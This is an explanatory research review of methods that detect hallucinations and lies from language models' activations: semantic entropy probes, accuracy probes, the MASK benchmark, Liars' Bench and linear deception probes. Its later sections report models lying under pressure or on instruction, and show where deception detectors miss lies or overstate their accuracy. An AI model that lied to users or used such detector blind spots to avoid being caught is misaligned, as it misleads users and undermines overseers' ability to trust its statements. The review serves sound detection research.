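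Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, train probes on whole claims. According to Shin's (2026) seminar slides on the method, a second language model breaks the answer into single claims, and an automatic fact-checker labels each claim using sources such as Wikipedia or a web search. Only training requires the fact-checker. The probe predicts the label from the claim's hidden state, which can come from the model that wrote the answer or from a smaller one. Han and colleagues tested models of up to 405 billion parameters. They report results comparable to methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. When the hidden state comes from a smaller model, that model reads a statement it didn't write, as in the early truth probes.

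Detectors for reasoning models need to work on long chains of reasoning. Lu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 label each step of a chain by whether it introduced incorrect or unsupported information, then trained several detectors on the same labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, their own probe had an AUROC of 0.88 and SAPLMA had 0.83, but Bürger and colleagues' truth-direction method had only 0.60. That method was built for single affirmative or negated statements. Its low score may mean that reasoning errors don't lie along the same direction as false statements, or only that the method works poorly on long text.

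### Text the model reads and text it writes

Many researchers still evaluate detectors on supplied text, because it is easier to control. Servedio and colleagues objected that Azaria and Mitchell's false sentences, such as one about a zebra that flies, were too absurd for a language model ever to write. They rebuilt the dataset with false sentences to which the model assigned nearly as much probability as the true ones, or more, and dropped facts that the model seemed not to have learned. SAPLMA's accuracy on Llama 2 7B, averaged over the five topics they rebuilt, fell from about 83% to 74% at the middle layer. Training SAPLMA on the new sentences raised its accuracy only to 77%. The absurd falsehoods had therefore made the task easier, but they did not account for all of SAPLMA's success. It was much less accurate on answers that the models had written themselves.

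*Correctness Is a Direction* describes another problem with using supplied answers. The researchers first subtracted the activation for a question alone from the activation for the question with its correct answer. This direction was very consistent across questions, but it was worse at picking correct answers than the model's own probabilities. It mostly encoded the presence of an answer. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers gave a direction that separated right from wrong. With 50 labelled questions, it detected incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's probabilities.

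Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report much higher scores from an equally simple approach. They used supplied pairs of factual and hallucinated responses from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, and three models of about 7 billion parameters. The averages over the nine combinations were:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
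| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Difference-of-means direction alone | 0.834 |
| Everything except that direction | 0.499 |

None of twelve more complicated designs beat penalised logistic regression. HaloScope and TSV, which need more elaborate training, scored 0.606 and 0.710 on these texts. Lee and colleagues caution that both methods were designed for model-generated answers.

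The other dimensions raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952 even though they are useless by themselves. This can happen when they share noise with the dimension that separates the two groups. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for factual text and −1 for hallucinated text, plus random noise, and the second number is the same noise alone. The difference of means uses only the first number, where the noise blurs the two groups. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise and separates the groups perfectly, although the second number alone carries no information about which text is factual.

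The 0.499 figure is also less informative than it looks, because removing the difference between two groups' averages leaves logistic regression with almost nothing to distinguish them by. The same would happen with French and German sentences. The result confirms that a linear probe relies on the difference in means, as it must, but not that this difference reflects truth. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation, but an audit by Namjoo and colleagues found that negation and other features of style also distinguish TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones.

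Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to supplied pairs, and a small test they ran shows why. They used 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to TruthfulQA questions, 447 factual and 370 hallucinated. The best probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. The difference-of-means direction from the supplied answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. It was almost at right angles to the direction that separated right from wrong among the model's own answers, with a cosine of −0.095. One possible reason is that the model assigned enough probability to its own mistakes to write them, but would never have written many of the supplied falsehoods.

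## What do semantic entropy probes measure?

Accuracy probes need a checked answer for every training question, and they often fail on kinds of question absent from their training data. In 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the semantic entropy probe (SEP), which learns to predict whether a model's answers to a question would differ in meaning if the model answered it many times. Training an SEP doesn't require knowing the right answers, because the labels come entirely from the model's own behaviour.

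### Entropy over meanings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) developed it further. Like EigenScore, the method assumes that a model that has learned an answer will give it consistently. But a model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so measuring how much the token strings vary would overstate the model's uncertainty.

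To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to a question, usually ten, and group them by meaning before measuring how much the meanings vary. A separate language model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. The check takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as equivalent.

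Requiring entailment in both directions can sort answers into too many groups. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put these compatible answers in separate groups and counted the difference as uncertainty.

The semantic entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

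where $p_k$ is the share of the sampled answers in group $k$. Another version of the formula uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, and it works about equally well. For ten samples, three possible outcomes are:

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same meaning | $1 \times 0$ | 0 |
| Three meanings, given 6, 3 and 1 times | $0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30$ | 0.90 |
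| All have different meanings | $10 \times 0.1 \times 2.30$ | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy is a score for a question rather than for any one answer. If a model gives a right answer six times and a wrong one four times, the entropy is 0.67 whichever answer a user sees. Semantic entropy can therefore be used to flag a risky question, but not to identify which sampled answer is right.

### Wrong and arbitrary

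Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes name the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

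Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions. They also exclude lies that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They think it is unhelpful to call all of these hallucinations, because different mechanisms cause them even if the results look alike. In the example of Australia's capital, they target the unlucky guess but not the lie or the honest error. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

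Their tests don't isolate confabulations, however, because they measure how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers of any kind. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over strings and 0.687 for an accuracy probe on the model's final activation. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations must be a main category of error, because the accuracy probe did worse even though it could in principle have caught other errors too. The inference is shaky because the probe was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, which may be why it did worse.

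### One activation instead of ten answers

Sampling ten answers takes up to ten times as much computation as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to cut the number of samples needed by 41% on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) had already limited sampling to the training of a probe.

To train a semantic entropy probe, researchers let the model write its most likely answer to each training question, and they save an activation. They then sample ten more answers at temperature 1, where the model picks each token with roughly the probability it assigns to that token. They compute the semantic entropy from these ten answers.

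Next, they turn the entropies into the labels "high" and "low" with the threshold $\gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy for question $j$, and $\bar{H}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two groups. Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.4, 1.8 and 2.2. A threshold between 0.4 and 1.8 gives groups that average 0.2 and 2.0, and the squared distances add up to 0.16. Moving the threshold below 0.4 or above 1.8 raises the total to 1.79, so the method chooses a threshold between 0.4 and 1.8.

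The probe is a logistic regression from the activation to the label. In use, the model answers once, and the probe outputs the probability that semantic entropy is high. Kossen and colleagues tried taking the activation at the last token of the answer and at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. With the second position, the probe can estimate how uncertain the answer will be from a single forward pass, meaning one run of the question through the model.

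The method also works with other definitions of meaning. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains SEPs on code generation, where two programs belong to the same group if they behave the same way.

### How well the probe predicts entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested SEPs on models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. For short answers, the probes' AUROC for telling high from low entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95 and generally rose towards the later layers. Probes at the end of the question did only slightly worse than probes at the end of the answer.

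Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, where the probes for Llama 2 7B did very well even in early layers, which come before most of the model's processing. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", its semantic entropy can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however little it knows. Kossen and colleagues point out that a probe could therefore get a high AUROC on BioASQ just by recognising yes-or-no questions.

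They also ran an experiment in which the question stayed the same and only the model's uncertainty should have changed. TriviaQA comes with passages that make the answers easy to find. Without the passages, Llama 2 7B was right 26% of the time and its semantic entropy averaged 1.84, about what six equally common meanings would give. With them, accuracy rose to 78% and average entropy fell to 0.50. The SEP was trained without passages, but its predictions also fell, from a cluster around 0.9 to much lower values.

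This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on the topic or wording of the question. A control with an irrelevant passage would make the evidence stronger, because adding a passage also makes the input longer and changes its format. If predictions stayed high in that control, that would rule out the possibility that the probe is just responding to extra text. The 26% is also hard to reconcile with the 64.8% accuracy the paper lists elsewhere for the same model on TriviaQA.

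### Do SEPs transfer better than accuracy probes?

Kossen and colleagues compared SEPs with accuracy probes as detectors of wrong answers. When they trained and tested both on the same dataset, the two performed about equally, with average differences of less than three AUROC points in either direction, even though SEPs were trained without being given the correct answers. When they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three, SEPs did better by 7.7 points on Llama 2 7B, and by between 2.2 and 10.5 points across six combinations of model and answer length. SEPs still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples.

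Later comparisons are less favourable to SEPs. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) scored detectors on four measures, averaged over several models. On BioASQ, an SEP and a correctness probe performed about equally well. On a second medical dataset, the correctness probe was better on all four measures. Sampled semantic entropy beat both probes on both datasets.

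*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) presents the biggest challenge to SEPs' advantage. Its detector, CLAP, is a nonlinear accuracy probe that takes as input the activations of an answer's last token at every layer instead of one. CLAP shrinks each activation to 128 numbers and treats the layers as a sequence, like words in a sentence. A small attention network then learns which layers to use.

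Suresh and colleagues tested transfer on 20 pairs of training and test sets, drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of simple facts: which country a city is in, when a player was born and who acted in a film. CLAP's AUROC was 15% higher than that of SEPs on Llama 3.1 8B and 45% higher on the original Llama 7B. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69.

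Reading all the layers can't account for most of this gain, because CLAP beat a plain linear accuracy probe on the last layer by only 1% to 6%. The plain probe must therefore also have beaten the SEPs comfortably, which is the opposite of what Kossen and colleagues found. The datasets may explain the difference. Three of the five in the newer study each contain a single type of question, while the earlier study used four broad collections. Which label transfers better seems to depend on the training and test tasks.

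Neither kind of probe is safe to use on an unfamiliar task without checking. When Suresh and colleagues trained CLAP on TriviaQA answers from Llama 7B, it had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the questions about cities. It was more useful on familiar tasks. They tested it with three older models on TriviaQA and on a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Without CLAP, an average of 42% of the models' answers were right. When the models refused to answer whenever CLAP flagged an error, 68% of the answers they gave were right, but they refused 52% of the questions. When they instead retried flagged answers with a different method of choosing tokens, and refused only if CLAP flagged the new answer too, 66% of the answers were right and refusals fell to 27%.

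### Uncertainty in place of truth

Kossen and colleagues present semantic entropy probes (SEPs) as an extension of the work on truth directions. They cite papers by Burns, Azaria, Marks, Li and their colleagues as evidence for a direction that predicts whether statements and answers are correct. They still use a linear probe on the activations, but argue that it should learn semantic entropy instead of correctness. They also cite the critique of unsupervised knowledge discovery led by Farquhar, and suggest that SEPs may be the best unsupervised detector of hallucinations because the other methods have the kinds of problems it describes.

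CCS and SEPs both avoid truth labels, but Burns and colleagues still designed CCS to find truth, through the consistency that truth should have. SEPs are trained on labels that don't depend on whether an answer is true. Kossen and colleagues write that SEPs can "capture truthfulness", but this holds only where uncertain answers tend to be wrong and certain ones right.

A sound reason to train probes on semantic entropy instead of correctness is that uncertainty is internal to the model, while correctness depends on outside information that may be noisy. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, the label for "Canberra" would change from right to wrong, but an existing model's activations and semantic entropy would stay the same. A probe for correctness has to rely on activation patterns that correlate with being right, and these may differ between subjects.

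As evidence, Kossen and colleagues show that probes predict semantic entropy with a higher AUROC than they predict accuracy. This would be expected if activations represent uncertainty more directly than accuracy, but a property can also be easy to predict for trivial reasons, as with the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ.

The argument also isn't specific to uncertainty. What a model believes, if it believes anything, is as internal as how much its answers vary, so belief should also be a better target than correctness. Researchers choose semantic entropy because they can compute it by sampling, whereas there is no agreed way to label a belief. This makes training practical, but the resulting detector measures uncertainty rather than belief.

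### Ten answers of "Sydney"

Suppose that a researcher samples ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" from models in each of the five cases described at the start:

| Case | The model believes | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | Canberra | Canberra 10 times | 0 |
| Lie | Canberra | Sydney 10 times | 0 |
| Honest error | Sydney | Sydney 10 times | 0 |
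| Insincere truth | Sydney | Canberra 10 times | 0 |
| Guess | Nothing settled | Sydney 6 times, Canberra 4 times | 0.67 |

Only the guess gets a high score. The lie and the honest error get the same low score as the honest truth, so an SEP trained on these questions would learn to put all three in the "low" group. An SEP that matched its labels perfectly could not distinguish an honest error about the capital from a consistent lie about it.

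Semantic entropy misses a lie only if the model gives the same false answer each time. If a model encoded the correct answer but named a different wrong city each time, its semantic entropy would be high and the method would flag it as unsure. This warning would be useful to someone relying on the answer, even though uncertainty would not be the cause of the errors.

A real SEP never matches its labels perfectly, so its score might also change when the model lies. This could happen if, for instance, both lying and uncertainty produced activations that represent an answer as doubtful. Training doesn't encourage the probe to respond to lying, and it penalises the probe for giving a high score to an answer that the model repeats ten times.

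### How often are models confidently wrong?

How much this limit matters depends on how often models repeat their mistakes, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in its default response and in all of 15 further samples. They counted such errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, for nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy can therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

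They then tested several detectors on the two kinds of error separately. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC over four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
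| Accuracy probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Accuracy probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The definition of a self-consistent error nearly guarantees that semantic entropy will fail to detect it. An error counts as self-consistent only if 15 samples agree, so ten fresh samples will nearly always agree too, and the entropy will be near 0. Some correct answers vary between samples and therefore have higher entropy than these errors, which is how an AUROC can fall below 0.5.

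The accuracy probes do worse on self-consistent errors but stay well above chance, even when trained on the other dataset. So activations contain some signal that correlates with error even when the model consistently gives the same answer. Tan and colleagues didn't test SEPs, but a probe trained to predict semantic entropy is unlikely to pick up that signal. Ignoring correctness may help SEPs transfer somewhat better, but it may also make them miss the errors that users are least likely to suspect.

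A smaller study suggests that such errors aren't confined to old models or unusual questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 TriviaQA questions to two models from different families and sampled three more answers per question. One model made nine errors, and all three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of them. The other made eight, with full agreement in two. Three samples are a weak test of consistency, since a model that gives a wrong answer 80% of the time will give it three times in a row about half the time. Still, asking for a confidence score with the answer predicted correctness much better than agreement between samples did (AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790).

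Most repeated errors don't seem to come from shared misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The larger model presumably knows more, which lowers the overlap, but an error learned from widespread text should appear in both models.

Tan and colleagues used this lack of overlap to build a better detector. They feed the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, train another probe on the verifier's activations, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors, and adding Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier raised it to 0.879. The best weighting gave the verifier 85% of the weight. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, it was 100%, so the first model's activations contributed nothing.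 As in the cross-model tests by Obeso and colleagues, the detector then measures whether the answer fits what another model has learned, not whether the first model represented it as true.

### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

Accuracy probes may end up measuring uncertainty when the questions change. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They added a linear probe to each model and adjusted the model's weights with adapters. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training set never included the test topics.

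Multiple choice made it possible to compute two quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. $C$ is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose that the options for Australia's capital are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and a model gives Sydney 97% and each of the others 1%. Then $H$ is 0.17 and $C$ is $1 - 0.17/1.39$, or 0.88, while the accuracy is only 0.01. A well-trained predictor of accuracy should output almost 0 here, and a predictor of consistency should output almost 0.9.

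Before training, models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics. But on science and medicine, it followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The probe greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

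Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions tracked consistency again. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions resembled consistency rather than accuracy.

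Yax and colleagues describe the two signals as first-person and third-person knowledge. A model has direct access to how concentrated its own answers are on any question, but it has to learn from examples how accurate it tends to be on a topic, as an outside observer would. When moved to the middle of the network, the probe still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This supports the distinction and makes it unlikely that the probe was merely copying the option probabilities from the model's last layer.

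These findings could explain the good transfer that Kossen and colleagues reported. If the part of an accuracy probe that transfers to a new task mostly measures consistency, then training on entropy from the start leaves out the part that doesn't transfer. The set-up differs, though, because these models chose among given options without reasoning, and the adapters changed the activations that the probe used.

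The accuracy probes of Tan and colleagues are a partial counterexample, since they scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors from a dataset they weren't trained on. However, the only wrong answers in their training data were self-consistent errors. Consistency therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the probes had to rely on another signal, which partly transferred to the new dataset. The errors a detector is trained on may matter as much as the label it is trained to predict. A probe trained on ordinary errors, many of which vary across samples, can do well using consistency alone, so training does little to make it learn anything else.

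Yax and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text containing falsehoods may represent a falsehood as strongly as a truth, and that both may produce the same internal signal. This would be a deeper limit, because errors that the model makes consistently may then be impossible to detect from its activations. But the argument applies only to falsehoods that the model represents as true. A model that keeps repeating a lie also represents the right answer, so its activations could reveal the conflict even when its output is consistent.

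## Can internal-state methods tell an honest error from a lie?

Most hallucination detectors learn from labels that group lies, honest errors and unlucky guesses together. A few researchers kept part of the distinction by checking whether a model that answered wrongly could have answered correctly. To detect lies, researchers also have to know what the model believed when it made the false statement, which is hard to find out without a working lie detector.

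### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers a model gives because it lacks a fact from wrong answers it gives despite having the fact. In the first case the model should look the fact up or decline to answer, while in the second it may only need a better prompt.

Some researchers test what a model knows by asking it each question six times, once taking the most likely token at every step and five times with some randomness. If all six answers match the reference answer, the model counts as knowing it, and if none does, the model counts as ignorant. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used the same test in *HACK* and set aside the questions that fell in between, which they report were fewer than 6% of the total. The three models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion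 parameters, counted as knowing the answers to about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions.

The researchers then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, using prompts that might cause errors. One prompt began with three false answers to other questions. Another, full of typos, described two students who needed only a passing grade. Even a request for complete accuracy turned some right answers into wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful. The share of these questions answered incorrectly ranged from 4% to 24% across prompts, models and datasets.

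Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations to sort answers into three equally common classes: correct, wrong despite knowledge, and wrong from ignorance. Its accuracy was around 50% with the milder prompts and 60–70% with the planted false answers, compared with 33% for guessing. But a classifier could score 67% by identifying every answer that was wrong from ignorance and choosing at random between the other two classes. Identifying those answers may only require detecting that the questions are obscure, so the three-way accuracy is weak evidence that activations reveal when a model is contradicting its own knowledge.

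Classifiers trained only on known questions avoid this problem, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. They also transferred between prompts: training on the prompt with planted errors and testing on the one about the two students lowered accuracy by about 5 points at the middle layer. Training them on another model's wrong answers worked less well. The models also made errors on different questions, even among questions that both models in a pair knew, so researchers have to build the labels separately for each model.

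### Is an error despite knowledge a lie?

*HACK* ties its categories to the distinction in *Truthful AI* and calls errors despite knowledge "dishonest" hallucinations. The knowledge test doesn't quite support that word. Applied to the capital of Australia, it would give these labels:

| Six answers to the plain question | Answer to the altered prompt | Label | What it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
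| Canberra 6 times | Canberra | Correct | Honest truth |
| Canberra 6 times | Sydney | Error despite knowledge | Lie, or a slip |
| Sydney 6 times | Sydney | Error from ignorance | Honest error, or a lie told every time |
| Sydney, Perth, Melbourne and so on | Any wrong city | Error from ignorance | Guess |

A person who knows that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean might still say "Pacific" when flustered, and that would not be a lie. The test shows that the model can produce the right answer in another context. It does not show whether the model represented "Pacific" as false while writing it, and without that representation a lie detector would have nothing to detect.

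Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by steering 48 attention heads, adding the difference between the mean activations for correct and wrong answers. They reasoned that steering can bring out a fact only if the model has it. Steering corrected 13–21% of the TriviaQA errors labeled as made despite knowledge and 5–7% of those labeled as made from ignorance. The gap supports the labels, but part of it may have little to do with truth. A small change in the prompt had already flipped the answers in the first group, so they should be easier to flip back. Sadeghi and Becker found that even steering in a random direction corrects some answers of this kind.

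They also sorted the errors that models made despite knowing the answer by how certain the model was, using the probability of the answer's first token, the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy. The model counted as certain in between 9% and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. A detector that relies on uncertainty should miss these confidently wrong answers. Methods that abstain when a model is unsure did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on this group, while probes on activations did about equally well on both. Adding more confidently wrong answers to the probe's training data raised its score on them a little further.

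Tuning a model to follow instructions makes its certainty a worse guide. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked questions in the voice of a child with a school project. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors on facts it knew had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. They excluded honest errors, in which the model is certain of a wrong answer that it takes to be true, and left them for later work. This research therefore compares known facts stated wrongly with known facts stated correctly, and shows little about how a confident false belief appears in the model's internal states.

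### Features for known and unknown entities

A model may also represent whether it knows anything about the subject of a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

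Each $d_j$ is a direction, and $a_j$ is how strongly it is active. For any one activation, most $a_j$ are zero. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can recognise.

"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The study then scored each direction by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A direction active for 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The best directions, in the middle layers, worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active on known entities such as "LeBron James", and another on unknown ones such as "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist.

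Steering showed that these directions affect behaviour. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" direction worked partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which the model needs in order to retrieve facts about the entity. The dictionary came from the base model, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

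This signal can help identify guesses. If a model gives a birthplace for someone it doesn't recognise, it is probably making the birthplace up. But a model lying about LeBron James would presumably still recognise him, and so would a model that had learned the wrong birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction in a chat model that was stronger before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". This suggests that the direction tracks uncertainty, but a model can lie without being uncertain.

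### Asking for the belief separately

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count lies without looking inside the model. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. To measure belief, they ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, they pressure the model to say something else, for example by having it write publicity for a client with something to hide. Another language model then extracts the claim in each response, and a program compares the claims.

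This procedure classifies honest errors correctly. A model that says "Sydney" both in neutral conditions and under pressure counts as honest but inaccurate, while one that says "Canberra" in neutral conditions and "Sydney" under pressure has lied. By the same rule, a model that switches from "Sydney" to "Canberra" has also lied, even though its second answer is true. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies.

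The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Zou and colleagues had suggested on weaker evidence that honesty might decline as models grow. But these models came from different developers with different training methods, so size may not be the cause.

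A benchmark like this supplies the labels a detector needs if the neutral answer is still what the model believes under pressure. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim new evidence, because those could change what the model believes. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. They built intent into the scenarios rather than checking it case by case. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the six types of scenario skips the neutral questions, because the system prompt tells the model the facts it has a reason to hide.

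### Linear deception probes

By 2025 researchers were training probes specifically on deception. The best known is a linear probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors, often called the Apollo probe. According to Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, it is trained on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences, with a system prompt that tells the model to be honest or deceptive. The last five words of each sentence are removed, and the probe learns from the last five tokens that remain. The score for a new response is the average of the probe's scores over all its tokens. The training contrast is much like the one behind Zou and colleagues' honesty vector, so the probe could learn to recognise an instruction to deceive instead of deception itself.

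Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match that figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The threshold should be set so that 1% of ordinary responses have an average token score above it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens scored above it.

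The share of tokens a threshold flags can differ a lot from the share of responses it flags. If 98 ordinary responses of 100 tokens each all score 0.1, and two ordinary responses of five tokens each score 0.8, a threshold just above 0.1 flags only 0.1% of tokens but 2% of responses, twice the intended 1%. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, though the probe's ranking of responses hadn't changed. A detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms depends on a few extreme cases, so it is much more fragile than an AUROC.

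Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and co-authors released in 2025, tested detectors on a wider range of lies, including lies by models fine-tuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that the Apollo probe and an older method based on follow-up questions both performed near chance in many of its settings. The benchmark has since become a common test for lie detectors. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

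Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. In one setting, a model counts as lying to prevent harm if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with 34% of them in the examples labelled as lies and 13% in those labelled honest. If the answer marked as correct is wrong, the response labelled as a lie may be true.

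### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues published their own, larger study in June 2026. The first part examines lies told on instruction by 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers gave each model TriviaQA questions it could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, along with one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged.

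They compared four detectors. The first was the Apollo probe. The second was their own Did-You-Lie probe, for which they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, then read the activation at its "yes" or "no". The training examples included both lies the model admitted and lies it denied, so "no" could follow either a lie or an honest answer, and the probe couldn't succeed by reading that word alone. For the third, the older method from Liars' Bench, they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the response and classified the response from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", without using activations. The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's written reasoning and answer but not the system prompt.

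All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Earlier researchers had mostly tested models no stronger than Llama 3.3 70B. These correlations make it less likely that probes stop working as models improve.

But this test consists almost entirely of honest truths and lies, so a detector of plain falsehood could do as well as a detector of lies. Another problem, according to Cooney and colleagues, is that a model asked to play a role may adopt the role's false belief. They treat the test mainly as a way to compare detectors and rely more on the second part of the study.

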